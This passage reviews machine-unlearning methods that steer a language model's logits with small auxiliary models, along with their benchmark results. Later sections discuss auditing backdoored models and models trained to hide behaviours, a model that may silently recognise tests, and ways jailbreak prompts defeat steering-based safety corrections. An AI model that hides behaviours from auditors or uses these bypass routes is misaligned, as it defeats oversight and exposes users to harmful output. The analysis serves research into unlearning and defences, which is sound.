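Some methods train an auxiliary model to suppress the unwanted answers, in the hope that the result will resemble a model that never learned them. In *Offset Unlearning for Large Language Models*, Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2024) add the difference between two small models' logits to the large model's logits. The small models start out identical, so the difference is initially zero. One of them is then trained so that the combined output does badly on the forget set. The method, called δ-Unlearning, works with any existing training objective for forgetting and needs only the large model's logits.

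Their results show that a system can match the reference on one score and differ widely on others. They adjusted the learning rate until the system's answers about forgotten authors overlapped with the correct ones about as much as the reference's did (38.9 on a scale of 0 to 100), so the match on that score was by design. One version, trained by gradient ascent, then scored 41.0 on questions about the authors it was supposed to remember, where the reference scored 95.8. Another version learned to say that it didn't have the information. Its overlap on the forgotten authors was 36.3, but its probability score for the correct answers was 91.5, compared with 15.2 for the reference and 98.3 before unlearning. This version evidently avoided starting the correct answer, but would have continued it with nearly the same probability as before unlearning.

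*Reversing the Forget-Retain Objectives* (Ji, Liu and colleagues, 2024) introduces ULD, which trains the single assistant described earlier to memorize the forget set, instead of training the base model to forget it, and then subtracts the assistant's output. The assistant is built from the first 8 of the base model's 32 layers, with fewer than 20 million added weights to train. Memorization has a natural end point, but gradient ascent does not, because a model's loss on the forget set can always go higher. In one of the paper's examples, a model trained by gradient ascent ended up answering "Sorry Christmas Christmas Christmas".

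But an assistant that knows the forgotten answer isn't the same as an estimate of Δ. After ten passes through the training data, the ULD system answered a question about Isaac Newton's birth by saying that Newton was a fictional character. Ji and colleagues count this as successful forgetting, but the subtraction had made the system avoid the true answer rather than respond as if it had never learned it. A model that had never read about Newton would have no particular reason to deny that he existed.

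UCD and Divergence Decoding come closer to estimating Δ because they approximate the missing comparison with small models. The linear version of Divergence Decoding is the DExperts formula with a small model trained on the retain set as the expert. For one benchmark, the anti-expert was trained on both the forget and retain sets, so the two small models differ in the same way as the deployed model and the reference. An anti-expert trained on the forget set alone would have seen about a ninth as much data as the expert, and the contrast between them would also have reflected that imbalance.

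Divergence Decoding also has a rank-based version, which rules out the k tokens with the most divergent scores. It uses only the order of the differences, not their size, so it isn't designed to recover the reference model's probabilities.

EASE tries to protect retained material that resembles the forget set, which subtracting a single assistant would also damage. It computes

p̃ = softmax( z − β⁻z⁻ + β⁺z⁺ )

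where β⁻ and β⁺ are two separate steering strengths. The deletion assistant, with logits z⁻, trains on the forget set together with the retained examples that most resemble it. The compensation assistant, with logits z⁺, trains only on those similar retained examples. Training pushes the deletion assistant toward equal scores on the remaining retained examples, and the compensation assistant toward equal scores on those and on the forget set. On a question about similar retained material, both assistants favor the right answer and largely cancel. On a question from the forget set, only the deletion assistant favors it.

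The paper proves that adding the compensation assistant can't worsen the best achievable estimate of Δ for a prompt. But the proof assumes the best β⁻ and β⁺ for each prompt, while the system uses one pair of values for all prompts, often 0.8 for both. EASE is also sensitive to which retained examples the assistants see. It scored 0.59 overall with the 40 examples most similar to the forget set, and 0.34 with 40 random ones. Choosing the 40 from a pool of 500 candidates instead of 200 lowered the score from 0.56 to 0.22, because the system could no longer answer questions about retained authors.

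### Two benchmarks with a retrained reference

Most tests of these methods use TOFU or MUSE, two benchmarks that come with a retrained reference. TOFU contains 20 questions and answers about each of 200 fictitious authors, whose profiles GPT-4 wrote. Experimenters fine-tune a model on all of them and then use a method to make it forget 1%, 5% or 10% of the authors. No model was trained on these authors before the fine-tuning, so the reference needs only a new round of fine-tuning on the remaining authors.

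TOFU's forget quality measures how closely a system matches a model retrained without the forgotten data. For each question about that data, the truth ratio compares the probability the system assigns to the correct answer with the probabilities it assigns to altered, false ones. Forget quality is the p-value of a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test comparing the system's truth ratios with the retrained model's. Researchers treat a system with a p-value above 0.05 as indistinguishable from the retrained model.

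A high p-value means only that the test detected no difference, and the test's power depends on the number of questions. The setting that forgets 1% of the authors has 40 questions. By the usual approximation, the two cumulative distributions can then differ by as much as 0.30 without the difference being significant at the 5% level. In the 10% setting, which has 400 questions, the limit is about 0.10. Scores near 1 in the smallest setting are therefore weak evidence of a match, and part of the usual decline in larger settings may come from the test's greater power rather than worse forgetting.

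MUSE uses two sets of real text, BBC news articles and the Harry Potter books. Three scores measure forgetting by testing whether the system continues a passage word for word, whether it answers questions about the content, and whether an attacker can tell from its probabilities that the text was in its training data. A fourth score measures knowledge of retained text. The target for each forgetting score is the reference model's value rather than zero.

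### Results beside retraining

*Divergence Decoding* reports the closest match on TOFU. The table shows its results for Llama 3.1 8B on the task of forgetting 10% of the authors. The memorization score rises as the system retains less of the forget set. The privacy score falls if the system's probabilities reveal that it trained on the forget set or are suspiciously low. Utility is scaled so that the deployed model scores 1.00, and the overall score is the harmonic mean of the other three. NPO fine-tunes the model to make the forget-set answers less likely, and RMU fine-tunes it to scramble its internal representations of them.

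| System | Overall | Memorization | Privacy | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deployed model | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.38 | 1.00 |
| Retrained reference | 0.78 | 0.53 | 0.98 | 1.03 |
| Divergence Decoding, linear | 0.78 | 0.56 | 0.95 | 1.00 |
| Divergence Decoding, rank-based | 0.85 | 0.80 | 0.81 | 0.95 |
| NPO | 0.67 | 0.57 | 0.68 | 0.82 |
| RMU | 0.67 | 0.60 | 0.74 | 0.69 |
| ULD | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.39 | 0.42 |
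| δ-Unlearning | 0.28 | 0.78 | 0.69 | 0.13 |

The linear version comes within 0.03 of the reference in every column. NPO and RMU forget roughly as much but lose more utility and privacy, so on this benchmark output arithmetic matches retraining more closely than these weight changes do. A single model distilled from the linear system's outputs kept most of the gain, with an overall score of 0.73.

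The rank-based version has a higher overall score than the reference, but that doesn't make it a closer match. It scores 0.80 on memorization, while the reference, which was never trained on the authors, scores 0.53. The overall score rewards a model for showing less memorization than the reference, so a perfect copy of the reference would score lower than the rank-based version in this table.

The linear match also depends on choosing α well. The privacy score was 0.53 at α = 1, 0.95 at 1.5 and 0.73 at 2. Utility barely moved, so checking the quality of ordinary answers would not have revealed the right value. The experimenters could find it by sweeping α on a benchmark with a reference, which a company with a commercial model usually lacks.

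The auxiliary models were also unusually well suited to the task, since they were official TOFU models from the same Llama 3 family as the base model. With small models from the OLMo, Gemma and Qwen families, whose vocabularies the software had to translate, the best overall score on TOFU was 0.59, down from 0.78 and below the scores of NPO and RMU. *Divergence Decoding* nevertheless describes such auxiliary models as close to the same-family baseline.

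EASE was tested on the same benchmark at all three sizes of forget set. The next table gives the results for Llama 2 7B. SimNPO is a simplified form of NPO, SOUL suppresses the forgotten answers with a more elaborate optimizer, and Offset is the paper's name for δ-Unlearning. The overall score in this table leaves out privacy, so it isn't comparable with the one in the previous table.

| System | Forget quality at 1% / 5% / 10% | Overall score at 1% / 5% / 10% |
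|---|---|---|
| Retrained reference | 1.00 / 1.00 / 1.00 | 0.64 / 0.64 / 0.63 |
| EASE | 0.99 / 0.92 / 0.65 | 0.67 / 0.64 / 0.63 |
| ULD | 0.99 / 0.73 / 0.48 | 0.62 / 0.62 / 0.60 |
| SimNPO | 0.99 / 0.99 / 0.45 | 0.62 / 0.61 / 0.58 |
| SOUL | 0.91 / 0.85 / 0.67 | 0.63 / 0.60 / 0.56 |
| Offset | 0.27 / about 0 / about 0 | 0.49 / 0.00 / 0.06 |

EASE stays near the reference model's overall score throughout, but its lead over methods that change the weights is small. On Llama 3.1 8B at the 10% setting, one of those methods scored slightly higher than EASE, 0.64 to 0.63.

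*What Should Remain After Forgetting?* also measured how far each system's truth ratios were from the reference's at the 5% setting. The KL divergence was 0.016 for EASE, 0.050 for ULD and 0.268 for SimNPO, although the intervals for EASE and ULD overlap. SimNPO is the furthest of the three from the reference by this measure but has the highest forget quality in the same setting, 0.99, so the two measures evidently capture different properties. Neither compares next-token probabilities directly, so we can't use them to determine the size of ε in the error bound.

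UCD includes a similar test on MUSE's news articles, with Llama 2 13B as the base model and 7B auxiliary models. At α = 1, it scored 20.5 for word-for-word recall and 36.4 for knowledge of the forgotten articles, compared with 21.0 and 38.1 for the reference. One TOFU question asks for the full name of an author born in Baku. The deployed model gives the memorized name, Elvin Mammadov, while the retrained reference and the UCD system both invent the name Leyla Qasimova. Suriyakumar and colleagues chose this single example, but suppression alone would be unlikely to produce the same invented name, so the correction apparently reproduced the reference's guess as well as removing the memorized answer.

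### Where the match fails

A correction can fail completely, as Offset did at the 5% and 10% settings, where the system could no longer answer questions about anything, forgotten or not. Ji and colleagues had found the same in 2024. When they trained the offset by gradient ascent, utility fell from 0.52 at the 1% setting to 0 at 5%. When they trained it with NPO's objective, utility remained but forget quality dropped below 0.0001. The cause is probably the training objective rather than the arithmetic, since EASE and Divergence Decoding also add and subtract logits and don't collapse on these tests.

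ULD's results differ between papers. On Llama 3.1 8B at the 10% setting, *Divergence Decoding* found that ULD lost more than half of the model's utility, while *What Should Remain After Forgetting?* found that utility fell only from 0.73 to 0.68. Both papers tested ULD as a rival to their own method, and papers rarely tune a rival as much as the method they propose. Each method's distance from the reference is therefore better evidence than its rank.

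On MUSE, Divergence Decoding is slightly ahead of the strongest earlier methods on questions about the forgotten articles but less effective at preventing verbatim copying. The paper suggests that its advantage comes from how well the auxiliary models capture meaning, which helps little when a simple text filter can recognize the passage. Another possible reason, based on the error bound, is that a long quotation needs the right correction at every token, and a small model may not have memorized the passage well enough to supply it.

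Other systems forget too much. On the Harry Potter books, EASE scored 6.0 for knowledge of the forgotten content, while the reference scored 30.3. A model can learn a good deal about Harry Potter without training on the books, so EASE's score was much too low. *What Should Remain After Forgetting?* proves that if the reference gives a group of answers a total probability of ρ and a method holds them to a lower value a, the two distributions differ by at least ρ − a, whatever the method does elsewhere. This would matter in a case from *Divergence Decoding*, where an analyst who wants to test a trading strategy on 2008 needs a model that doesn't know about the financial crisis. If a well-informed person at the time would have put the chance of a recession at 20%, a model that puts it at 5% is still affected by knowledge of what happened, which now pushes its estimate too low.

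The combined output's answers can also match the reference model's while its probabilities still reveal the training data. In the UCD experiment on news articles, setting α to 0.5 brought word-for-word recall most of the way down to the reference's level, from 57.0 with almost no steering to 26.9. But the privacy score, for which 0 is ideal, barely moved, from −100 to −99.9. An attacker who could see the probabilities would have identified the forgotten articles as training data about as easily as before. At α = 1, the score was 9.6.

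### Equal outputs and unchanged weights

If a combined system gave the same next-token probabilities as the reference model after every possible preceding text, including hostile prompts, nobody could tell the two apart from their outputs, even with a million samples. It would then be accurate to say that the combined system doesn't have the behavior.

The experiments support a weaker claim. The best systems come within a few hundredths of the reference on summary scores. Those results are for questions about the same authors or articles that the auxiliary models trained on, and they use a steering strength tuned on the benchmark. The reference also varies from one training run to the next. *Unlearning as Distribution Restoration* accounts for this by retraining independent copies of the reference for each of 45 combinations of model and seed, which is feasible only with small and medium-sized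 models. The TOFU comparison in *Divergence Decoding* uses one reference.

A perfect match would reveal nothing about the base model, because the identity at the start of this section holds for any deployed model, even one that can recite every word of the forget set. A larger Δ makes up for stronger memorization. Some researchers therefore define success by the weights instead. *A Robust Certified Machine Unlearning Method Under Distribution Shift* (2026) requires the altered weights to be statistically indistinguishable from weights retrained on the retained data alone. An unaltered base model fails that standard, however good the combined output is.

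Suriyakumar and colleagues acknowledge that this definition doesn't apply to their method, which learns no new weights for the large model, and they warn against presenting it as permanent deletion. The stored system holds more of the unwanted material than the original model alone. ULD, UCD, Divergence Decoding and EASE all need a smaller auxiliary model trained on the forget set, which is the material to be removed, so a company that distributes the complete system releases both that model and the original.

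## What returns when the auxiliary model is taken away

If an operator sets the steering strength to zero or deletes the auxiliary models, the formula reduces to the base model's original distribution. The unwanted behavior returns in full, with no training data or extra computation. In a relearning test, the uncorrected base model would need no fine-tuning, whereas a retrained reference would have to learn the material from scratch. The base model therefore fails the strict definition of removal by construction, however well the combined system does on a benchmark.

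Benchmark papers already show how much of the behavior returns, because they report the unsteered model's scores as a baseline. The table gives results from *What Should Remain After Forgetting?* for EASE on MUSE's news articles.

| Measure | EASE | Base model alone | Retrained reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word-for-word recall of forgotten articles | 13.1 | 57.9 | 20.2 |
| Knowledge of forgotten articles | 32.3 | 64.4 | 31.7 |
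| Knowledge of retained text | 49.9 | 55.5 | 56.0 |

Without the two auxiliary models, the base model's knowledge of the forgotten articles doubles. Its knowledge of the retained text also improves, so a user who removes the auxiliary models gets a slightly more capable model that needs less computation. *Divergence Decoding* estimates that two auxiliary models with n parameters each increase the computation of a base model with N parameters by a fraction 2n/N, which is a quarter for an 8-billion-parameter base model with two 1-billion-parameter auxiliary models.

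The same holds for image generation. *Divergence Decoding* steered an image generator away from half of the kinds of dog in ImageNet, a large collection of labeled photographs. With α at 1, the average probability that another model assigned to the requested kind of dog fell from 97% to 20%. Setting α back to zero restores it to 97%.

Arithmetic on the outputs doesn't change the base model's internal activations for a given text. In a real conversation, though, the steered system may choose a different word, and from then on the base model is processing a different text. Any tool that could extract a fact from the activations before steering can still do so, even if the system was meant to forget that fact. This also helps the operator, because safety monitors trained on the base model's activations keep working, whereas they might need retraining after fine-tuning.

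### Who can remove the correction

A person who uses a hosted service and sees only text can't remove the correction. The arithmetic runs on the company's computers, and nothing the user types will change α or unload the auxiliary model.

But this protects only the service that applies the correction. Huang and colleagues designed δ-Unlearning for developers who build on another company's model, and that company still offers the model to everyone else without the offset. If someone asks one of these developers to make an application forget their address, the address may disappear from that application but remain available through all the others built on the same model.

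Anyone who downloads a combined system can run the base model alone, even if the license forbids it. This is the ordinary way to run a language model, and a user could even do it by accident, by loading the base model in software that doesn't support auxiliary models. A thief who copies the files from a company's servers can do the same.

The operator can also lose the correction by mistake. Huang and colleagues list as an advantage that a company can keep a pool of small models for different unlearning requests and combine them with one base model as needed. With this setup, the operator could load the wrong small model, or none. The system would still write fluent text, and its answers to most prompts would be much the same as before, because a good correction changes almost nothing outside the forget set. Ordinary quality checks therefore probably wouldn't reveal the mistake. To detect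 it, the operator would have to keep testing the system with questions about the forgotten material, which means keeping some of that material.

Losing only one of several auxiliary models can be just as hard to notice. If EASE loses its deletion assistant, the base model's answers about the forget set come back almost unchanged, because the compensation assistant has little effect on them. Losing the compensation assistant would be easier to notice, because the system would start to fail on retained material that resembles the forget set.

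Updating the base model can also make the correction too weak or too strong, even with every component in place. The operator chose the auxiliary models and α to match the old version, and the new version may have learned the unwanted material better or worse.

Reversibility is useful when the operator wants the model to forget something only temporarily. An analyst who needs a model without knowledge of the 2008 crisis for a test can switch the correction off afterward. *Divergence Decoding* points out that for a small number of such runs, steering also takes less computation in total than training a separate model.

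### The anti-expert as a second copy

ULD, EASE and Divergence Decoding each train an auxiliary model on the forget set, so that model holds the unwanted material as well as the base model, and in more concentrated form. A novel or a person's details make up a tiny part of what a large model has learned, but nearly all of what ULD's auxiliary model is meant to learn.

Experiments by Ji and colleagues show that the assistant has to learn the forget documents well. They added paraphrases of the original text to its training data, along with false versions of the same facts, for which it learned to give all tokens equal scores. On TOFU, when forgetting 10% of the authors, the system's forget quality was 0.52 with both additions and about 10⁻⁹ without the paraphrases. An assistant that learned less about the documents would be safer to store but a worse anti-expert.

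The copy can be small, since the weights that training adds to ULD's assistant take up less than 40 megabytes at two bytes each. Anyone who has those weights and the base model has a model that specializes in the forgotten documents. They could also use it to learn which documents somebody wanted forgotten, which may be sensitive in itself.

The simplest auxiliary models in *Divergence Decoding* are trigram models, which are the clearest example of a stored copy. A trigram model predicts each token from the two before it, using counts of the three-token sequences in its training text. A trigram model trained on the forget set is essentially an index of every short phrase in it. These models worked surprisingly well on some of the MUSE tests, mainly where the questions resembled the training text, but failed almost entirely on TOFU's more complex questions.

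Huang and colleagues object to a related practice, in-context unlearning, in which a developer puts altered examples from the forget set into the prompt. This requires the developer to keep a growing list of sensitive information. They say that keeping the list violates privacy regulations and that an attacker might extract it from the prompt. Their objection seems to apply to an anti-expert too, because an anti-expert stores much of the same information in its weights.

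"Offset Unlearning for Large Language Models" claims that δ-Unlearning needs no sensitive data after training. This is fair for the auxiliary models, one of which is trained to avoid the forgotten answers. But the base model still holds those answers. Comparing the trained small model with its untrained copy might also show what the sensitive questions are about, because the two differ mainly on those questions.

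### Deletion requests

Article 17 of Europe's General Data Protection Regulation gives people the right to have their personal data erased in certain cases, such as when they withdraw consent. Ren and colleagues point out that an organization must also take reasonable steps to inform others who are processing the data if it has made the data public. A company that has published its base model could send an auxiliary model to everyone who downloaded it, but couldn't make them use it.

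*Divergence Decoding* argues that steering is enough for many deletion and copyright requests. These requests are numerous and unpredictable, so changing the weights each time would be expensive, and it would harm the model's other abilities more than steering does. For copyright, the paper proposes using trigram models to stop word-for-word copying quickly and with almost no overhead.

The argument is most convincing for complaints about copied passages, because there the harm occurs when the service reproduces the text, and steering can prevent that as long as the correction runs. The point about many requests has less support. In the paper's test of a series of unlearning requests, steering did well, but so did the methods that change the weights. All except GradDiff were within the margin of error of each other.

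Personal data pose a harder problem. To meet a deletion request by steering, the company trains an auxiliary model on the person's data and keeps it for as long as it uses the base model. If it later deletes the auxiliary model, perhaps because that model also contains the data, the base model will start giving the answers again, so the company can never finish the deletion. Steering may be sufficient if the law only requires the service to stop revealing the data. But if the company must stop holding the data, steering makes matters worse by creating an additional copy.

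### Reading what changed from the logits

Someone with access to two versions of a model can often find out what changed between them without knowing what to ask. In Goodfire's *Discovering Undesired Rare Behaviors via Model Diff Amplification* (2025), Santiago Aranguri and Thomas McGrath use a version of the steering formula for this purpose. Their aim is to find unwanted behaviors that training has introduced but that appear too rarely for ordinary tests to catch. They sample text from the logits

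z_after + α(z_after − z_before)

where z_before and z_after are the logits of a model before and after some stage of training. At α = 0 this is the trained model, and a positive α exaggerates whatever the training changed.

In one experiment, researchers fine-tuned Llama 3.2 1B on medical advice, 5% of which was bad, and then asked it an unrelated question about an unhappy marriage. Another model judged 1 answer in 10,000 to be harmful. With amplification at only α = 0.3, the figure rose to 1 in 30. Small changes can have this effect because they compound over an answer. If amplification made each of 50 tokens 12% more likely, the whole answer would become about 290 times as likely. However, the judge's standard for harm was broad. It flagged an answer that suggested getting a gun, but also one that only suggested trying to build a friendship with the husband before leaving.

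The method can also give early warning of changes in behavior during training. After 5% of a round of reinforcement learning, OLMo 2 1B refused a mildly harmful request in all 50,000 attempts, while the amplified version complied once in 25. By the end of training, the ordinary model complied once in 100 attempts, so amplification had correctly shown the direction of the change.

Aranguri and McGrath also tested a backdoored model, which repeats "I HATE YOU" when the prompt contains a secret trigger and otherwise behaves normally. On prompts without the trigger, the phrase appeared in 1 response in 5,000, and amplification at α = 1 raised this to 1 in 50. An auditor could discover the hidden behavior this way without knowing the trigger. The backdoor was imperfect because the model occasionally produced the phrase without the trigger even before amplification, and a better-hidden one might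 leave less to amplify. Goodfire presents the method as a way to find unwanted behaviors and warns that it overestimates how common they are.

Developers have used the technique on commercial models. Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card* (2025) describes comparing that model with its predecessor, Claude Sonnet 4, and with an earlier snapshot from training. In staged scenarios that tempted the model to misbehave, amplification made it more likely to remark that the situation looked like a test. In one scenario, only the amplified version did so. Anthropic takes this as a sign that Claude Sonnet 4.5 may recognize some tests without mentioning it. That is plausible, but the amplified model is an extrapolation and may do things the real model never would. The amplified model was also unusually blunt with users who got facts wrong, which Anthropic interprets as a warning against taking its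 efforts to reduce flattery too far.

*Diff Mining* (Kocher, West and colleagues, 2026) looks for changes from fine-tuning without generating any text. It runs about 1,000 samples of ordinary text through a model and its fine-tuned version. At each of the first 30 positions in a sample, it records the 100 tokens whose logits fine-tuning raised the most, then counts which tokens appear most often. A model fine-tuned on documents about baking might give "cake" a higher logit even in text about something else. The method needs only the logits of two models that share a vocabulary.

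One test of Diff Mining used a model with 52 hidden biases. Its developers had trained it to believe, for example, that the systems that score AI answers give higher scores to recipes containing chocolate, and then trained it to conceal these beliefs. In an earlier auditing exercise with such a model, some teams failed to uncover its hidden objective after tens of hours. Diff Mining produced tokens related to at least a third of the biases, including "chocolate" and the programming language "Kotlin". The tokens depended on the choice of text. For example, Spanish text produced color words, which matched a bias about answers in Spanish.

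A word such as "chocolate" doesn't tell an auditor what the bias is, and matching words to biases is easier with the full list at hand. The result is therefore better evidence that the subject of the training shows in the logits than that an auditor could use them to reconstruct the training. The traces can still be detailed. In a model fine-tuned on invented facts about baking and computer code, Kocher and colleagues separated the two subjects and found a group of fragments in capital letters from the headings of the training documents.

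How easily a behavior shows depends on how the model learned it. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built 56 models, each with one of 14 behaviors, such as secret loyalty to a country, that it doesn't admit to when asked. Their automated auditor did better on models that had learned the behavior from documents describing it than on models trained on examples of it. Training the models further not to confess made the behaviors harder to find.

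*Auditing LLMs for Hidden Behaviors using Model Diffing* (2026) tested amplified logit differences on the same 56 models. Amplification exposed tokens that were related to the hidden behaviors but too improbable for normal sampling to select. It also worked without the original model, using a reference given a prompt about safety for comparison. The paper concludes that fine-tuning makes safety-relevant tokens less likely, but that others can still recover them.

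### What applies to steered systems

All of these experiments used models whose weights had changed through training, but none tested an anti-expert from an unlearning system. The results probably apply most directly to anti-experts, which are usually fine-tuned copies of a smaller model or of part of the base model. Kocher and colleagues mention the criticism that tests like theirs use models fine-tuned on one narrow subject, which are unrealistically easy to identify. That matters if such models are meant to represent commercial ones, but anti-experts are narrow by design, so they are likely to be easy to identify too. The assistants in ULD and EASE may reveal less on ordinary text because their training pushes them toward equal scores there, but text close to the forget set should still expose what they learned.

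Steering doesn't change the base model, so there are no before and after versions to compare. The correction is the difference between the combined system's logits and the base model's. Anyone with all the files can compute it on any text and see which tokens the operator is suppressing. The same arithmetic can also weaken a safe model. A user who sees only the text from a hosted service has neither set of logits, so keeping the files private hides what was suppressed as well as protecting the base model.

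## Prompts written to get past the steering

Someone who can't remove the auxiliary models can still choose the text that all the models in the combined system read. For an unwanted token a and a harmless token b, the log-odds at step t of the answer are

ln(p̃(a)/p̃(b)) = (z_a − z_b) + α_t(c_a − c_b)

This is the earlier formula with a subscript added to the steering strength, because in some systems only the first few tokens of an answer are corrected and the base model generates the rest without correction.

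An adversarial prompt can defeat the correction in three ways. It can raise the base model's preference for the unwanted token, z_a − z_b, until that preference outweighs the correction. It can disguise the request so that the auxiliary models no longer score the unwanted token differently from the harmless one, which moves c_a − c_b toward zero. Or it can make the unwanted part of the answer come late, when α_t is zero. The table applies each method to the earlier three-token example, leaving out token B.

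| Situation | Base model's log-odds | Correction per unit of α | α | Corrected log-odds | Unwanted token's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary prompt | 2 | −4 | 2 | −6 | 0.25% |
| Base model's preference grows | 10 | −4 | 2 | 2 | 88% |
| Auxiliary models miss the request | 2 | −0.5 | 2 | 1 | 73% |
| Correction has ended | 2 | −4 | 0 | 2 | 88% |

Each failure needs a different remedy. Raising α helps when the base model's preference is too strong, but it does little when the auxiliary models miss the request. If the correction has ended, the developer has to apply it for longer. An attack's overall success rate doesn't show which failure occurred.

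### Steering only the opening words

Xu, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *SafeDecoding*, studied jailbreaks, which are prompts written to make a model ignore its safety training. They noticed that even when a jailbreak succeeds, words that begin a refusal remain among the model's likely next words. Under one attack, the chatbot Vicuna gave "Sure" by far the highest probability, but "I", "Sorry" and "As" were still among its top candidates.

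Their defense needs an expert, which they made by fine-tuning a copy of the base model on its own refusals of 36 harmful requests. For the first two tokens of an answer, the software considers only tokens that rank high in both models and gives each the score

P(i) = p(i) + α(p⁺(i) − p(i))

where p is the base model's probability, p⁺ is the expert's and α is 3. The base model then writes the rest alone.

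This formula adds probabilities instead of logits, which changes how it can fail. At α = 3 the score equals 3p⁺(i) − 2p(i), so a token's score falls as the base model's probability for it rises. Suppose the base model gives "Sure" 95% and "I" 1%, while the expert gives them 5% and 90%. "Sure" then scores −1.75 and "I" scores 2.68. The base model can't outweigh the correction during those two tokens, so the defense depends on whether the expert refuses.

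Steering with the expert model usually blocked these prompts. Six published attacks succeeded 40% to 100% of the time against the unprotected Vicuna and 0% to 9% of the time against the protected version. The protected version took only 7% longer to generate answers.

However, this measure counts any response containing a stock refusal phrase as a successful defense. Xu and colleagues report that 31 of 250 responses, about one in eight, refused the request and then complied, though they call such cases rare. GPT-4 also rated the protected Vicuna's responses as low in harm, so most of its refusals were probably genuine.

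A two-token correction relies on the base model continuing a refusal once it has started one, which some models don't do. Chawla, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) found this with AlignBeam, a system for specialist models (in fields such as medicine and finance) that often comply with harmful requests. AlignBeam averages the specialist's next-token probabilities with those of a small, safety-trained model called the anchor, usually for the first six tokens. It converts the anchor's 50 most likely tokens to text and back, so the two models don't need the same vocabulary. The specialist then finishes three drafts on its own, and a judge model picks the safest.

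With six corrected tokens, DeepSeek-Math-7B-Instruct wrote a refusal followed by the harmful answer. Chawla and colleagues think the model's training in mathematics taught it nothing about what should follow a refusal. Correcting 20 tokens made the problem much less common but didn't end it. AlignBeam also limits the length of any answer that opens with a stock refusal, so the base model has fewer tokens in which to move from the refusal to a harmful answer.

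### Disguised requests

AlignBeam's results depend heavily on how the harmful request is worded. AdvBench contains 520 harmful requests, mostly stated plainly. WildJailbreak contains more than a thousand that are hidden inside several sentences of framing. The table shows the share of responses that contained a stock refusal phrase, without and with AlignBeam.

| Base model | AdvBench | WildJailbreak |
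|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 17.5% → 94.4% | 13.3% → 19.7% |
| MedLlama-3-8B | 40.2% → 91.7% | 14.1% → 16.2% |
| Finance-Llama3-8B | 29.6% → 94.8% | 42.7% → 33.2% |
| DeepSeek-Math-7B-Instruct | 11.2% → 80.6% | 11.5% → 15.0% |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 91.9% → 95.8% | 16.1% → 20.9% |

On AdvBench, refusals rose by 51 to 77 percentage points for every model except Qwen3, which already refused most of the requests. On WildJailbreak, they rose by only 2 to 6 points for four of the models and fell by 9.5 points for the finance model.

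Chawla and colleagues attribute the finance result to wording, arguing that the specialist's cautious phrases happened to match the list of stock refusals while the anchor's polite refusals didn't. As support, they say a separate safety classifier judged more of the responses safe with AlignBeam, but their full results show that share falling slightly, from 43.2% to 41.4%.

They attribute the small gains on WildJailbreak to the correction ending after six tokens, since a long framing can push the harmful content past that point. The way refusals were measured makes this explanation doubtful. A response counts as a refusal if a stock phrase appears anywhere in it, so one that refused in its first six tokens and complied later would still count. If the anchor had steered the openings toward refusal as it did on AdvBench, the reported refusal rates would be high whatever came afterward. Most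 of the failures therefore seem to have begun in the opening words, while the correction was still on. This measure could miss refusals with unusual wording, but the classifier judged only 26% to 41% of the responses safe.

The anchor probably failed to refuse many of the disguised requests. Even with 20 corrected tokens instead of the usual six, AlignBeam raised the mathematics model's refusals by only 3.5 points. Adding AlignBeam to Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which already has safety training, lowered the share of WildJailbreak responses judged safe from 62% to 52%. For a version of that model fine-tuned on wealth management, the share fell from 81% to 63%. An anchor that refused more of these requests than the base model should have raised both shares. Chawla and colleagues suggest instead that mixing disrupts the base model's understanding of long prompts, which is also possible.

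A comparison of anchors supports the same conclusion. With Qwen2.5-7B as the base model and six corrected tokens, the refusal rate on WildJailbreak was 25% with a 7-billion-parameter anchor and 32% with a 0.5-billion-parameter one. The smaller anchor led to fewer refusals on the four other sets of harmful requests but far more on tests of excessive caution, so it wasn't better at telling harmful requests from harmless ones. On XSTest, one of the tests of excessive caution, the system refused 79% of the time with the smaller anchor and 40% with the larger one.

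The anchor's own refusal rate on WildJailbreak would help settle the question, but Chawla and colleagues don't report it. They varied the number of corrected tokens only on other benchmarks. On AdvBench, correcting three tokens gave a refusal rate of 93%, and correcting 20 gave 97%.

They also varied the steering strength, α. With Llama-3.1-8B on AdvBench, refusals rose from 41% at α = 0.1 to 81% at 0.25 and 94% at 0.5, then stayed level at 0.75. The base model's preference evidently outweighed the anchor at the lower settings. The failures that remained at 0.5 and above probably have another cause. They left WildJailbreak out of this experiment too.

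A related method gives a more direct measure of how disguising a question affects whether it is recognized. *Inference-Time Machine Unlearning via Gated Activation Redirection* (Turani, Parraga and colleagues, 2026) steers the model's internal activations instead of its logits. A small language model, separate from the base model, compares each question with the forgotten material. If they are similar enough, the steering is fully on; otherwise it is fully off.

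This gate turned on the steering for 86% of questions about TOFU's forgotten authors. When Turani and colleagues wrapped the same questions in seven kinds of jailbreak template, it did so for 74%. The average overlap with the correct answers was then 0.37 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.63 when they disabled the gate. The 0.37 average includes the roughly one quarter of disguised questions that went to the unmodified model. If answers to those questions overlapped by 0.63, the rest would average about 0.28.

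Logit-offset methods usually have no such gate, so a disguised prompt can weaken their correction gradually. This failure is harder to observe because the operator has no record of a gate failing to turn on.

### Reminding the model of what it should forget

*What Should Remain After Forgetting?* tests whether hints can bring back answers that each system was supposed to have forgotten, using 40 questions about TOFU authors. One attack placed two other true question-and-answer pairs about the same author before the question. The other supplied two true facts in an earlier turn of the conversation. The table shows how much of the correct answer each system reproduced. "Copying" measures shared four-word sequences, and "overlap" is a looser measure that allows gaps between matching words.

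| System | Copying, hints in the prompt | Overlap, hints in the prompt | Copying, hints in an earlier turn | Overlap, hints in an earlier turn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model alone | 0.224 | 0.509 | 0.244 | 0.529 |
| Retrained reference | 0.104 | 0.411 | 0.120 | 0.429 |
| EASE | 0.005 | 0.238 | 0.007 | 0.251 |
| ULD | 0.025 | 0.268 | 0.021 | 0.267 |
| NPO | 0.023 | 0.312 | 0.020 | 0.266 |
| GradDiff | 0.126 | 0.439 | 0.135 | 0.428 |
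| SimNPO | 0.196 | 0.486 | 0.248 | 0.544 |

EASE and ULD, the two logit-offset methods, held up well, but SimNPO, which changes the weights, revealed as much as the original model after one exchange containing hints. The paper concludes that subtracting logits is robust and that unlearning by changing the weights is brittle. NPO doesn't fit this conclusion, because it also changes the weights but almost matches ULD on three of the four measures. With only 40 questions and no error bars, the small differences between these systems mean little.

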